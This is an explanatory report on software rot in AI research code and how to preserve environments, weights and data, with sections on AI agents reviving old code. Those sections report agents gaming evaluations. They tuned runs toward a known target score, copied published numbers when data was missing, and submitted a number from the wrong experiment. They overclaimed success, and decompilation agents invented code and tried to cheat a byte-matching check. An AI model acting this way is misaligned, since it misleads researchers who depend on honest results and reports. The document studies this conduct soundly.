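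Solarin also built each working Dockerfile twice in a row and compared the images byte by byte. Only 30 pairs were identical. Another 209 matched after a change to how Docker handles timestamps, and the other 884 still differed. Many of the remaining differences were in system logs and cached files, which rarely affect what a program calculates. For the 2021 group, matching hashes would prove that it had the student's environment. If the hashes don't match, the group should compare the package versions before concluding that anything important has changed.

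### Why an image is safer than its recipe

The failures in both studies happened during the build. A stored image avoids them because starting it doesn't require a build.

A built container image can keep working after its Dockerfile stops building. In April 2022, NVIDIA replaced the cryptographic key that Linux systems use to check its CUDA packages. Older CUDA images contained only the old key, so building from a Dockerfile that started with one of them and then updated the list of system packages, as most do, could fail with an error such as "NO_PUBKEY". The change didn't affect images that were already built, because running an image doesn't involve NVIDIA's package server.

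The same episode shows a drawback of strict pinning. NVIDIA repaired its images for CUDA 11.0 and later, as an employee explained on NVIDIA's forum. Users whose Dockerfile named one of these images by its tag, a label such as "11.6.2-base-ubuntu20.04", got the repaired image. If the Dockerfile instead used the digest, a hash of the image's contents, they still got the old image with the old key and had to install the new key themselves.

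*An introduction to Docker for reproducible research* (Boettiger, 2014) recommended keeping both the Dockerfile, which is the recipe for building an image, and the image itself. Docker can save an image as a single file, which another computer can load without contacting a registry (a website that stores images). A later user can then run the program both in the saved image and in a fresh build from the Dockerfile. If only the saved image works, newer software has broken the program.

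The recipe is useful even when the image works, because it shows which software the image contains and gives a later group something to edit when it ports the code. An image is hard to inspect or update, and it usually works on only one type of processor. It also preserves the security flaws in its software, so the group should run an image from 2021 without access to sensitive data and, if possible, without internet access.

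The student's image would not work on an H100, but it could still run on a T4 or a CPU and produce outputs to check a port of the code against.

### How stored images disappear

A container image helps only as long as it remains available. Malka and colleagues used logs to find where projects had uploaded 3,620 images. Less than two years later, 2,079 of these (57 percent) were no longer accessible, about twice the share of Dockerfiles that no longer built. Many of the images were probably by-products of routine builds that nobody meant to keep, but uploading an image to a registry clearly doesn't guarantee that it will stay available.

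Platforms withdraw images too, as Kaggle did with the old ones that Jin and colleagues needed.

NVIDIA deliberately deletes old CUDA images. According to *NEW* (2022), a notice about its support policy, NVIDIA stops supporting an image when it stops supporting the driver released with it. Six months later, it deletes the image from its own registry and from Docker Hub, the largest public registry. CUDA 11.7.1, for example, was due to lose support in May 2023, which made it eligible for deletion that November. The policy is meant to stop customers from using software that no longer receives security fixes. NVIDIA says its current policy also provides for deleting an image when a newer update of the same CUDA version comes out.

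Missing base images have already broken Dockerfiles. Apache had to change a Dockerfile for Submarine, its machine-learning platform, because `nvidia/cuda:10.2-base-ubuntu18.04` was no longer on Docker Hub. *ERROR* (2024), a bug report to the LLVM compiler project, records the same problem with a CUDA 8.0 image.

The first of these is the base image in the student's imagined Dockerfile, so the 2021 group's build would fail at its first line. Pinning the image by digest would not have prevented this. According to Ecosyste.ms, a fork of TransformerLens by Alan Cooney, the developer of CircuitsVis, pins a CUDA 11.6.2 image by digest. The digest prevents a different image from being silently substituted, but the build still fails if NVIDIA removes the original.

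Missing base images caused very few failures in the Docker study, but they are probably a bigger risk for research code that runs on GPUs than that result suggests. Most software doesn't need a CUDA image, and the builds in the study were less than two years old. Some research code doesn't need one either, because PyTorch's packages include their own CUDA libraries. The student could have started from a plain Ubuntu or Python image unless the project compiled its own GPU kernels, in which case she would have needed one of NVIDIA's development images.

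Docker, the company that runs Docker Hub, has come close to deleting old images from it several times. In August 2020, Docker (2020) announced that it would delete images from free accounts if nobody had uploaded or downloaded them for six months. Archive Team's *Docker Hub*, a page by volunteers who preserve endangered websites, puts the affected data at 4.5 petabytes. After users complained, Docker (2020) paused the plan until mid-2021.

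In March 2023, Docker announced that it would end its free plan for teams, which many open-source projects used, and that it might delete their data. It reversed the decision ten days later, according to Archive Team. In February 2025, it indefinitely postponed charges for storage and promised six months' notice before introducing any (Docker, 2025).

The terms of use that Docker (2026) put into effect on August 26 contain no rule about inactive images, though they allow the company to stop its services altogether. The subscriber agreement, which Docker (2026) updated on the same day, mentions possible limits on the "age of data stored". The student's image would therefore probably still be on Docker Hub if she had uploaded it in 2021 and left it alone. But the 2020 rule would have applied to this kind of image, which nobody downloads for years until somebody needs it.

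Services that help keep images working can end as well. Boettiger's article also recommended Docker Hub's Automated Builds, which rebuilt an image whenever its Dockerfile changed and so revealed some failures early. In May 2026, Docker announced that existing users would lose access to the service on April 1, 2027.

A copy outside the registry protects against all of these decisions. Anyone who publishes one has to check the licenses of the software inside it, because NVIDIA distributes its CUDA images under its own terms.

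### Nix and Guix

With Nix or Guix, the student could have left a recipe that is much more exact than a Dockerfile. The instruction `apt-get install python3` in a Dockerfile installs whatever Ubuntu's servers offer on the day of the build. Nix and Guix treat each package as the result of a function:

package = build(source code, dependencies, compiler, instructions)

In Nix, the same inputs should always give the same package. Nix calculates a hash from all the inputs and includes it in the name of the package's folder, so changing any input puts the new package in a different folder. Two versions of a library can therefore exist side by side without affecting each other. Builds normally run in isolation, so they can't use other software on the computer or download a newer version.

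Each dependency is also a package with exact inputs, so the student can pin the whole environment by recording one revision of Nix's public collection of recipes. Someone who uses that revision in 2026 gets the 2021 recipes for Python, the system libraries and the compiler. If prebuilt packages are no longer available, Nix can rebuild them from source, provided the source code still exists.

Malka and colleagues found evidence for this approach in an earlier study, where they repeated old Nix builds and compared them with the originals. They report that Nix can produce byte-identical packages at large scale. In their Docker study, no rebuilt image had the same hash as its original, and only four had the same contents in every file.

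The comparison favors Nix somewhat, because the packages came from a collection that volunteers maintain for this purpose. Docker's official images may be a fairer comparison than an ordinary project's Dockerfile. The result is also weak evidence about abandoned research repositories, because somebody would first have to write a good recipe for each one. The review covers articles that recommend Guix for long-term reproducibility, but their recommendations don't measure how well it works.

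GPU software is the weak point of both Guix and Nix. They depend on building packages from source, but NVIDIA distributes much of CUDA only as finished binaries under its own license. Guix accepts only free software in its main collection, so its users have to get CUDA elsewhere. Nix's collection includes recipes for CUDA, but users must explicitly allow proprietary software. Nix's main server generally doesn't offer prebuilt copies of packages that use CUDA, so users may also have to compile a GPU version of PyTorch themselves, which can take hours. If NVIDIA removes an old file from its website, neither system can recreate it.

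A team can use Nix or Guix together with containers, since both tools can produce ordinary container images. For the 2021 repository, the student could have written a recipe for a CPU-only version of PyTorch, which needs no NVIDIA software and is fast enough for the smallest GPT-2.

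## What has to be archived, and where?

An exact environment specification is useless if the files it lists have disappeared, and even a working environment can't replace missing weights or data. Some losses would be much worse than others for the group that wants to continue the 2021 work.

| If this disappears | What the group could do | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Write it again from the paper | Days to months, possibly without success |
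| The student's weights | Repeat her training from GPT-2's public weights | Perhaps half an hour on a GPU, but the numbers will differ |
| Training data | Collect it again or use something similar | Little for public text, a lot for human judgments |
| Container image | Rebuild it from the Dockerfile | Minutes if the build still works, days if it doesn't |
| Hosted demo | Run it on another server | Low if its code, weights and data survive |
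| Closed model behind a company's interface | Nothing, unless the company restores it | – |

The computation needed to replace weights depends mainly on the model's size. Training takes roughly 6ND calculations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Training the smallest GPT-2 further on 100 million tokens takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ calculations, or 25 minutes on a GPU that performs 50 trillion per second. Training a model with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10²² calculations. An H100 performing 400 trillion per second would need 58,000 hours, which costs about $175,000 at $3 an hour. Retraining would also produce a different model, so old findings about individual neurons would no longer apply.

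Human judgments also take a long time to replace. OpenAI's 2019 summarization experiment used 60,000 of them. Collecting that many again would take 1,000 hours at a minute each, and the new judges might have different preferences.

Anyone can copy a demo that only displays saved results. If a demo runs a model for each visitor, a web archive may save the page but not the program on the server. *Toward Long-Term and Archivable Reproducibility* (2020) warns that web archives have many limitations for scientific code and data.

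### How much does shared code help?

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) selected 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016 to reproduce. They dropped eight that needed inaccessible data or special hardware, then spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22 without contacting the original researchers.

| Outcome | Code and data available | Only data available |
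|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | 5 | 1 |
| Partly reproduced | 1 | 4 |
| Not reproduced | 1 | 5 |
| No result | 0 | 5 |

The team at least partly reproduced 86 percent of the papers with code and data, but 33 percent of those with data alone. If shared code made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. As with the well-documented ICSE packages, part of the gap may exist because researchers who share code are more careful.

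The team was generous in counting a paper as reproduced if every experiment they finished agreed with the original. Both the paper that introduced XGBoost, for which they finished two of four experiments, and another paper, for which they finished one of ten, counted as reproduced.

One of the papers Gundersen and colleagues failed to reproduce was an early interpretability paper by Zeiler and Fergus (2014), which visualized what the layers of an image network respond to. Gundersen's team found the paper's data but no code, and after 40 hours they had not completed any of its 20 experiments.

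Poorly documented or incomplete code did little harm in this small sample, so researchers shouldn't wait until their code is tidy to share it. Data problems were more serious. For five papers, the dataset online differed from the one in the paper, and four papers didn't explain how they had split the data into training and test sets. The team reproduced none of these papers. The archive should therefore contain more than the dataset's name. It should include the list of examples in each set and the exact data files, or at least their hashes.

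### Which links break?

For *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) checked the links to artifacts (code, data and other supporting files) in 1,487 papers from four leading conferences. Of the artifacts from 2017, 29.8 percent were gone, compared with 4.8 percent of those from 2022. Losses were highest on temporary drives such as Dropbox and Google Drive, at 32.6 percent, compared with 11.8 percent on personal homepages, 7.1 percent on dedicated platforms such as Zenodo and 6.4 percent on GitHub.

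Part of the difference between 2017 and 2022 comes from a move to better hosts. Websites and temporary drives held 55.6 percent of the artifacts in 2017 but 19.7 percent in 2022. The move can't explain the whole difference, and age seems to matter too. If the 2017 artifacts on websites and temporary drives had all been lost at the rate for temporary drives, and the rest at 7.1 percent, the total loss would be about 21 percent instead of 30.

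Surprisingly, the dedicated platforms did no better than GitHub, even though they are meant to store files permanently and many of their files were newer. Liu and colleagues don't explain this. Some links may have contained mistakes from the start.

Links for anonymous peer review are meant to expire. In August 2026, *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) found two repositories online under such links, but both links had expired by the time of the attempted download. Researchers who use these links need to replace them before publication.

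General-purpose software stays available longer than research artifacts. Courtès, Sample and colleagues (2024), in *Source Code Archiving to the Rescue of Reproducible Deployment*, tried to download the source code of every package in old releases of Guix. They found that 96.4 percent was still unchanged at its original address after one year, and 91.5 percent after five years.

Even these small losses can stop an environment from building, because it needs many packages. If it needs 50 sources and each independently has a 91.5 percent chance of still being available, the chance of finding all 50 is 0.915⁵⁰, or about 1 percent. Real losses are not independent, and popular packages are probably safer than average. But one of the files missing after a year was the source of a Java version that 184 other packages depended on.

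Bitbucket had one of the highest rates of dead links among code hosts. *Cited But Not Archived* (Escamilla, Klein and colleagues, 2024) collected repository links from 2.6 million papers and found that 94.8 percent of the GitHub links still worked, but only 75.9 percent of the Bitbucket links did.

In January 2026, Baudry, Gamage and colleagues checked 1.6 million repositories of artistic code for *Art in Humanity's Code* (2026). All 1,114 on Google Code and all 326 on Gitorious were offline because both services had shut down. About 5 percent of those on GitHub were also gone, probably because their owners had deleted them or made them private. Baudry and colleagues could still study the missing code because they had taken their whole sample from the Software Heritage archive. Their figures therefore leave out anything that disappeared before the archive copied it.

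### How Software Heritage works

Software Heritage is a nonprofit archive that Inria, a French research institute, launched in 2016 to preserve all public source code. Its programs regularly visit GitHub, Python's package index and many other sites, and copy each project with its development history. By May 2026, it held more than 400 million repositories from over 5,000 hosts, according to Baudry and colleagues. Anyone can also ask it to archive a particular repository, which usually takes a few minutes. The copy stays even if the owner deletes the original. Software Heritage's *Software rot* (2025) describes an astrophysicist who discovered all his code was gone from Bitbucket and found it in the archive.

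Every file, folder and commit in the archive has an identifier called a SWHID. *Software Pillar of Open Science* (Di Cosmo, 2025) lists the SWHID as the international standard ISO 18670. A file's identifier contains a hash of its contents. A folder's hash depends on the names and hashes of everything in it, and a commit's hash depends on the main folder and the previous commit. Changing one character in a script therefore changes the identifiers of the script, every folder that contains it, and the commit.

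These are currently the same hashes that Git normally uses, so the student could take the full commit hash from GitHub, put "swh:1:rev:" in front of it, and print the result in her paper. She can do this even if the archive has no copy yet, so she should also check that it has one. A web address works only as long as somebody keeps the right file there, but a reader can use a SWHID to check a copy from any source, including an old laptop.

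Guix uses Software Heritage as a backup. Guix records a hash of each package's source and first tries to download it from the original address. If that address no longer responds, Guix requests the code from the archive and checks it against the hash. Guix also publishes a list of all its sources so that Software Heritage can collect any it lacks.

Software Heritage unpacks compressed files and keeps only the contents, but Guix needs the original file, identical to the last byte. Courtès and colleagues helped solve this with Disarchive, a program that records how a file was packed and can later repack the contents the same way. It handled 97.3 percent of 41,521 compressed files. In January 2024, Software Heritage had at least 93.8 percent of the sources in the then-current version of Guix, compared with 71.7 percent of those in the May 2019 version.

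The backup can also suffer from software rot. Restoring Guix from 2019 also restores its 2019 recovery code, which could retrieve little besides Git repositories. pip has no comparable backup, and as of 2024 Python's package index had not committed to keeping old releases for any set period.

Software Heritage may also copy a repository too late. Escamilla and colleagues found that it had 68 percent of the repositories from the papers they studied, but only about 37 percent of the 2,823 that had disappeared from the web. Other web archives had pages from another 31 percent, though not necessarily the code, and the remaining 32 percent were in none of these archives. When Software Heritage had no copy at publication, it typically took about a year to make the first one. The archive has roughly doubled in size since early 2023, so its coverage has probably improved. Authors can avoid the wait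 by requesting a copy on the day they publish.

### GitHub, Software Heritage and Zenodo

Zenodo is a general research archive run by CERN, the European physics laboratory. It accepts data, model weights and saved container images as well as code.

| | GitHub | Software Heritage | Zenodo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Developing code | Preserving public code | Preserving research files |
| How files get there | Developers upload them | Automatic collection or a request | Researchers upload them |
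| If the owner deletes the GitHub repository | The original is gone | The copy stays | The copy stays |
| Permanent identifier | None | SWHID | DOI |
| Delayed publication | Private repositories | No | Yes |
| Large weights and datasets | Only with an extra service | Not collected as such | Yes, within size limits |

*NLP4RE Tools* (2024) recommends connecting a Zenodo account to GitHub, so that Zenodo automatically stores every release and gives it a DOI, a permanent reference number that papers can cite. If someone later uploads a corrected version, the old DOI still leads to the old files, with a note that a newer version exists.

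Zenodo has drawbacks for daily work. According to *An open framework for archival, reproducible, and transparent science* (2025), it has no container registry, and users can't clone a repository directly from it with Git. Without a registry, a later group would have to download a container image as a file and load it into Docker.

Software Heritage is the wrong place to archive weights. It seeks out only source code, though it also keeps other files it finds in a repository. Large weights often aren't in the repository, because GitHub limits the size of ordinary files and developers use Git Large File Storage instead. According to GitHub's *About Git Large File Storage*, the repository then contains only a small pointer to a file stored elsewhere, so copying the repository alone doesn't save the weights.

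### Weights that need an old Python class

Weights can also survive in a file that nobody can easily open. Suppose the student saved her whole model with `torch.save(model)`. The pickle file contains the weights but not the code for the model's class. It records only where to find that class, and Python has to import the class to load the file.

Transformers moved its GPT-2 classes from `transformers.modeling_gpt2` in version 3 to `transformers.models.gpt2.modeling_gpt2` in version 4. A whole GPT-2 model saved under version 3 therefore fails to load under version 4, even though its weights are intact. Setting `weights_only` to false turns off PyTorch's security check but doesn't bring back the missing class. Loading the model requires the old library or a workaround that redirects Python to the new location.

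With `torch.save(model.state_dict())`, the student would have saved only a list of names and arrays. The file would still be a pickle, but it wouldn't depend on the model's class.

The safetensors format from Hugging Face is simpler still. The first eight bytes give the length of a plain-text header, which lists the name, number format, shape and position of each array. The numbers follow the header. For the table that turns GPT-2's tokens into vectors, the header would give a shape of 50,257 by 768 in 32-bit format, which takes up 50,257 × 768 × 4 = 154,389,504 bytes. A programmer could write a reader in a few dozen lines, without PyTorch. The format is also safer than pickle because it has no place for instructions that run when someone opens the file.

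Nobody can tell from a list of arrays alone how to combine them into a working model, so the student should also archive the model's code, its settings and the tokenizer, which turns text into tokens.

Hugging Face's model hub is convenient for sharing weights, but owners can delete or rename what they upload. There is little evidence on how often they do. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) sampled 379 language models from the hub and could not access three of them. That is less than 1 percent, but most models on the hub were fairly new.

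Some projects identify a model without archiving it. The release for *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) gives the exact revisions of the models and data it used and hashes of the final weights, but omits the weights because of their size. A hash can't restore a lost file, so a team that publishes only hashes still has to keep the weights somewhere. Zenodo would be a good choice for the student's half-gigabyte model.

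### Experiments on models that a company has retired

Researchers can't archive the weights of a closed model because they never had them, so they can't rerun their experiments once the company retires the model. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) searched the abstracts of biomedical papers for the 50 most common language models and found 8,931 uses in 5,242 papers. In 42 percent of these uses, the company had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. Where a retirement date was known, the median time from publication to retirement was 538 days.

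Slow publication makes this worse. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, and 57 of the 172 papers that used it appeared afterward, so their readers could never repeat the experiments on the same model. The study left out papers that named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", whose experiments are even harder to repeat because nobody can tell which version the researchers used.

Safety researchers who test how commercial chatbots behave have the same problem. Interpretability researchers mostly avoid it because they need access to a model's weights, but some of their tools call hosted models, as OpenAI's tool for describing neurons did. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using open models for work that must stay repeatable, and storing the weights with the paper.

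Open models can disappear from a hosting service too. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions* (Sarkar, 2026) tested eight of them through one commercial service, which withdrew four within ten weeks. Anyone with a copy of the weights can still run a withdrawn model, but only if they have the hardware. The largest model tested has 675 billion parameters, so at one byte each, its weights alone would need nine GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

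### Reference outputs, a small test and a licence

Sarkar could continue the analysis after the models were no longer available because their outputs had been saved. The models had to list the rules and conditions that a prompt contained, and Sarkar measured how much the lists from repeated runs overlapped. The overlap is the number of items that appear in both lists, divided by the number that appear in either. If two runs each list five items and share four, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. The average overlap ranged from 0.39 for the least consistent model to 0.96 for the most consistent.

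Sarkar then checked the ranking, without calling any model again, by repeatedly drawing random samples of the prompts. The worst model stayed last in 99 percent of the samples, but the best kept first place in only 68 percent. Another model had returned no answers, perhaps because Sarkar's program stopped waiting too soon. Sarkar had not saved enough to tell, and can no longer find out because the service has since retired that model.

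*Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) proposes that researchers submit training logs, result files and the code that calculates the final scores. Five reviewers checked two examples. The short one took about five minutes and the longer one up to an hour. Result files can be forged, but that matters less to a later research group, which mostly needs them to find its own mistakes. They are also useful when the model is unavailable. This may become more common, since the share of papers with public code or weights fell in 2025 at the five large conferences in the study.

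Reference outputs for the 2021 repository would be small. For one text of 20 tokens, the student could save the residual stream after each of GPT-2's 12 layers, which is 12 × 20 × 768 = 184,320 numbers, or 0.7 megabytes in float32. The scores for every possible next token at every position would add 4 megabytes. She should also save the final numbers from the paper, and the token IDs so that a change in the tokenizer isn't mistaken for a change in the model.

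A small test would run the model on this text and compare each layer's results with the saved ones. It would take seconds on a CPU. If the group's port is wrong, the student can start looking for the error at the first layer that differs. The test needs a tolerance for rounding, which she could base on the difference between a CPU run and a GPU run. She should also test the experiment itself, for example by checking the effect of switching off one attention head, because a model can give the right predictions while a broken hook records nothing.

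The archive also needs a licence. Software Heritage copies code with or without one, but tells users to assume they have no right to reuse unlicensed code. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) found licence information in only 35.3 percent of 380 research repositories. The student's weights and data need licences as well, and those may depend on the terms of the material she started from. She and her two colleagues could have added a licence to the code in a few minutes in 2021. Without one, the new group may have to find all three of them in 2026 before it can publish a modified version.

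## Can AI agents get abandoned code running again?

Even if the student had archived everything, the new group would have to get her code working on current software. AI agents (language models that can run commands and edit files) now do much of this work cheaply. If they could repair any old repository in an hour, there would be little point in preserving its original software environment.

### Repairing 7,402 notebooks

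Guessing library versions had not helped, so Jin and colleagues kept the current environment and had a language model change the notebooks instead. The February version of their paper covers 7,402 Kaggle notebooks that no longer reproduced their original score. It excludes notebooks that timed out and 472 whose code and error messages were too long for the model's prompts.

Their program repeats four steps, up to 16 times:

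1. It runs the notebook and continues past any errors.
2. It grades the predictions and stops if the score is within 10 percent of the original.
3. Otherwise it chooses one of three prompts. If the notebook timed out, the prompt asks for faster code. If there were errors, it asks for repairs. If the notebook ran cleanly, it asks for a score closer to the original.
4. The language model writes a short plan and a complete new version of the notebook.

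The model was GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Its prompt included the error messages, the installed library versions, and the current and target scores.

This procedure restored 5,492 notebooks, or 74.2 percent. At least half of these needed only one new version. The model cost an average of $0.31 per notebook, or $0.42 per notebook restored, excluding GPU time for the reruns. Name errors fell from 51,772 to 405. Attribute errors were harder to remove, but 1,284 notebooks recovered their score even though some errors remained.

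### What counted as a restored notebook

The 10 percent rule is easy to satisfy in some competitions. If 90 percent of the test examples belong to one class, a broken notebook that always predicts that class has an accuracy of 0.90. This would count as restoring an original score of 0.95, because any score of at least 0.855 passes. The success rate of 40 to 45 percent in the October version of the paper may be lower partly because that version uses a t-test, though other details changed too.

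The model also had the target score. It couldn't just write down the number, because a separate program calculated the score from predictions on held-out data, but it could change the learning rate or the length of training until the score came close. In 1,233 notebooks, the run succeeded only after the prompt for a closer score. Without these notebooks, the success rate would be 58 percent. Some of the changes were probably genuine repairs, such as correcting a setting whose default had changed, but we can't tell which from the score alone.

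Errors were much easier to fix than silent changes. About 22 percent of attempts to repair an error restored the notebook's original score, compared with 6 percent of attempts to correct a notebook that ran cleanly but gave a different score. The gap arose partly because the program kept retrying the same hard-to-fix notebooks. An error message also points to a line of code, which a wrong score does not.

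Most changes were small, but they added up. On a scale where 1 means identical code, the notebooks' similarity to the original fell from about 0.8 after the first changes to about 0.5 after 16 rounds. A notebook changed this much may reach the old score by a different method.

This would be a serious problem in interpretability research. Suppose the 2021 paper reported that switching off an attention head lowered the score of the right word by 0.5. An agent that knows this number could try different example sentences until it gets 0.5, even if its hook is attached to the wrong head. The new group should leave the published result out of the agent's instructions and compare the agent's result with it themselves.

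### Agents that copied the published result

Direct evidence shows that agents misuse a known answer. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the code and data behind 54 papers and asked them 221 questions about the results. Claude Code answered 93.4 percent of the questions correctly and got every question right for 78.0 percent of the papers. Codex answered 62.1 percent correctly and got every question right for 35.8 percent of the papers.

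Ten of the questions were impossible to answer because data or code were missing, and the correct response was to report this. Both agents did so every time when they had only the available code and data. When they also had the paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these questions fell to 63 percent and Codex's to 90 percent, because they sometimes copied the published number. With a prompt that encouraged them to match the paper's results, Claude Code scored 70 percent and Codex 60 percent. Ten questions are a small sample, even with three runs of each.

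Access to the paper slightly raised accuracy on the full set of questions, to 94.5 percent for Claude Code and 65.4 percent for Codex. A paper can help an agent understand a confusing repository, but a group that provides one should require a log showing which run produced each number.

The high success rates apply only to code in fairly good condition. Apart from the ten impossible questions, Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that they had reproduced themselves, with identical output in three runs. The agents still had to handle missing packages and file paths from other people's computers, and Claude Code solved every such problem well enough to produce an answer. But the study can't show how often an agent would get code running that people had failed to run.

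### Small fixes work better than rewrites

CORE-Bench, a widely used test of whether agents can rerun research code, has a similar limitation because all its code comes from a platform where it had already run successfully. The hardest version gives an agent a paper's code, data and README, but not the Dockerfile or the commands to run. In 2024, the best agent solved 19 percent of these tasks.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues corrected errors in the test and removed shortcuts that let agents find answers without running the code. The best agent solved all 39 of the resulting tasks and the next four solved 38 each, so the test can no longer distinguish the best agents by accuracy.

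One task involved real software rot. It used an R program that combines data on how cancer cells respond to drugs. A package it needed conflicted with the installed version of Bioconductor, a collection of R packages for biology, and the paper's own code had bugs under R 4. One agent wrote a small replacement for the package, with only the one class the data needed. It then fixed the R 4 bugs, ran the full program and got the right value. Another agent couldn't install a different package, so it rewrote the analysis with different preprocessing and got the wrong value.

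Across the test, agents succeeded in 95.2 percent of the 269 runs where they found the cause of a problem and fixed it directly, compared with 67.8 percent of the 59 runs where they abandoned the original code and wrote their own. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where both approaches occurred. Rewriting may look worse than it is, because an agent may try it only after direct fixes have failed. Still, a group reviving old code has good reason to ask for the smallest change that works, which is also easier to review.

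Results also depend on the software that connects a model to files and commands. GPT-5.4 solved 95 percent of the tasks through OpenAI's Codex but 51 percent through CORE-Agent, a program written for this test. In one run through CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 found an empty data folder, searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from a different experiment. Claude Opus 4.6, also using CORE-Agent, repaired the broken links to the data and got the right answer.

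In a separate set of repeated runs, agents were right 93 percent of the time but reported an average confidence of 32 percent. Their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Nadgir and colleagues also measured how much time an agent saves. Five researchers tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 machine-learning and social-science papers. They worked alone in 25 sessions and with Codex in another 25, assigned at random. Sessions without Codex lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The real difference is probably larger, because five sessions without Codex reached the three-hour limit and none with Codex did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with Codex, the agent needed no help after the researcher started it.

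The participants coauthored the study. The experiment measured how quickly they finished but not how often their answers were correct, because the team had no independently verified results to check them against.

### Papers whose code nobody had checked

Agents succeed far less often when the papers were not selected for working code. *RECLAIM*, published in September 2026, gave agents 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference and whatever their authors had released. For each paper, the team chose the experiment that needed the least computing while still supporting the main claim, then set the number to reproduce, the tolerance, and a computing limit of up to 96 hours on an H100. For example, one agent had to train an image classifier with 16 examples per class and reach the paper's accuracy of 79.42 percent on satellite photos.

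A different language model then graded each attempt from its logs and files and treated the agent's own report as unproven. Human graders mostly agreed with its grades.

| What the authors released | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 27% |
| Data, but no code | 33 | 15% |

Each row covers different papers, so the table doesn't measure how much harder a paper becomes to reproduce without its weights or code. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the best agent in the first two rows, and the gap between its two results is small enough to be chance. It reproduced only 12 percent without code, and that drop is less likely to be chance.

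These papers were also too new for much software rot. Problems installing or building software were the main cause of failure in only 24 of 400 attempts. In 76, the agent ran the right experiment but its result fell outside the tolerance, perhaps because of a different random seed or GPU. In another 63, it wrote its own version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper. A group reviving older code would face these problems as well as outdated libraries.

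As in CORE-Bench, agents succeeded more often when they stuck to the original code. They ran the authors' own main script in 58 of the 73 successful attempts, compared with 160 of the 299 failures that the team classified. Agents' reports of their own success were again unreliable. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, but the grader confirmed only 10 of its runs.

An attempt cost $12.21 on average, mostly for GPU time, and each confirmed reproduction cost $66. That is far more than it costs to repair a Kaggle notebook, but less than most researchers earn in a day.

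Stronger agents would probably do better. The team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, ran each agent only once per paper, and used a deliberately simple program to connect the models to the computer. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, caution that a limit measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. Scores on CORE-Bench, for example, rose from 19 to 100 percent in about two years.

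In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face ran a larger experiment, inviting volunteers to reproduce papers from the ICML 2026 conference with agents of their choice and publish logs of their work. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51 percent of the papers, but only 266 papers, or 12 percent, were fully reproduced. For 242 papers, different teams got conflicting results. Some tests were small, and participants picked their own papers, so these figures are a rough guide at best.

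No published test appears to have given the strongest current agents a set of alignment or interpretability repositories that had been inactive for years. The Kaggle notebooks are old enough, but each is a single file with a target score. The other tests use full research code, most of which was new or already known to run.

### Why agents are so good at rebuilding old games

Agents have had more success with old video games. Hobbyists have long tried to reconstruct games' source code from the compiled programs, a process called decompilation. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that decomp.dev, a website for such projects, announced its closure on October 15, 2026. Its administrator wrote that a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years, but that agents had sped up the work so much that the site could no longer keep track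 of which projects people were leading.

Many of these projects have an unusually good test of success, which is whether the original compiler turns the new source code into exactly the same bytes as the published game. An agent can compare its compiled code with the game, change the source and try again for hours without a person checking its work, as TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains. Agents also had a head start, since volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of the games.

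*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a project that at first had no such test. Heumann used three agents to reconstruct a first-person shooter and a fourth to review their work. After a month they had decompiled about 80 percent of the game. It started, showed its menu and loaded maps, and the code was easy to read. But the agents had invented some of the logic and left out other parts. The reviewing agent had accepted the justifications in the others' comments instead of comparing the code with the original.

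Heumann then added an automatic comparison with the original program. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 (2009) and reports that the agents first tried to cheat the check. After three months, 83 percent of the functions matched the original byte for byte. The work cost about €1,200 with subscriptions, and Heumann estimated that it would have cost at least $200,000 without them.

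Research code usually comes with its source, so nobody has to decompile it. But even a correct port to new libraries can't match the old program byte for byte, so the best available check is to compare the port's outputs with the student's reference outputs, allowing for rounding. An agent could keep working on the port until the two agree. The group should hold back the reference outputs for one or two other texts and test the finished port on those, in case the agent has fitted its code to the examples it saw.

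An agent making such a comparison could also have sped up human-led revivals. Hugging Face's engineers found the difference between the two versions of Adam by checking their new program against the old one, and an agent could have run many of those checks.

### Does cheap repair make preservation unnecessary?

Cheap repair does weaken the case for preserving a working environment. Preparation pays when

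p · S > C

where p is the chance that somebody will revive the project, S is the number of hours the preparation would then save, and C is the number of hours it takes. Preparation therefore breaks even when p equals C/S.

Suppose the student needs four hours to build a container image, test it on another computer and archive it. Without agents, the new group needs 60 hours to get her code running from scratch, or 10 hours with the image, so the image saves 50 hours. If the chance of revival is 10 percent, the expected saving is five hours, slightly more than the four hours spent preparing the image.

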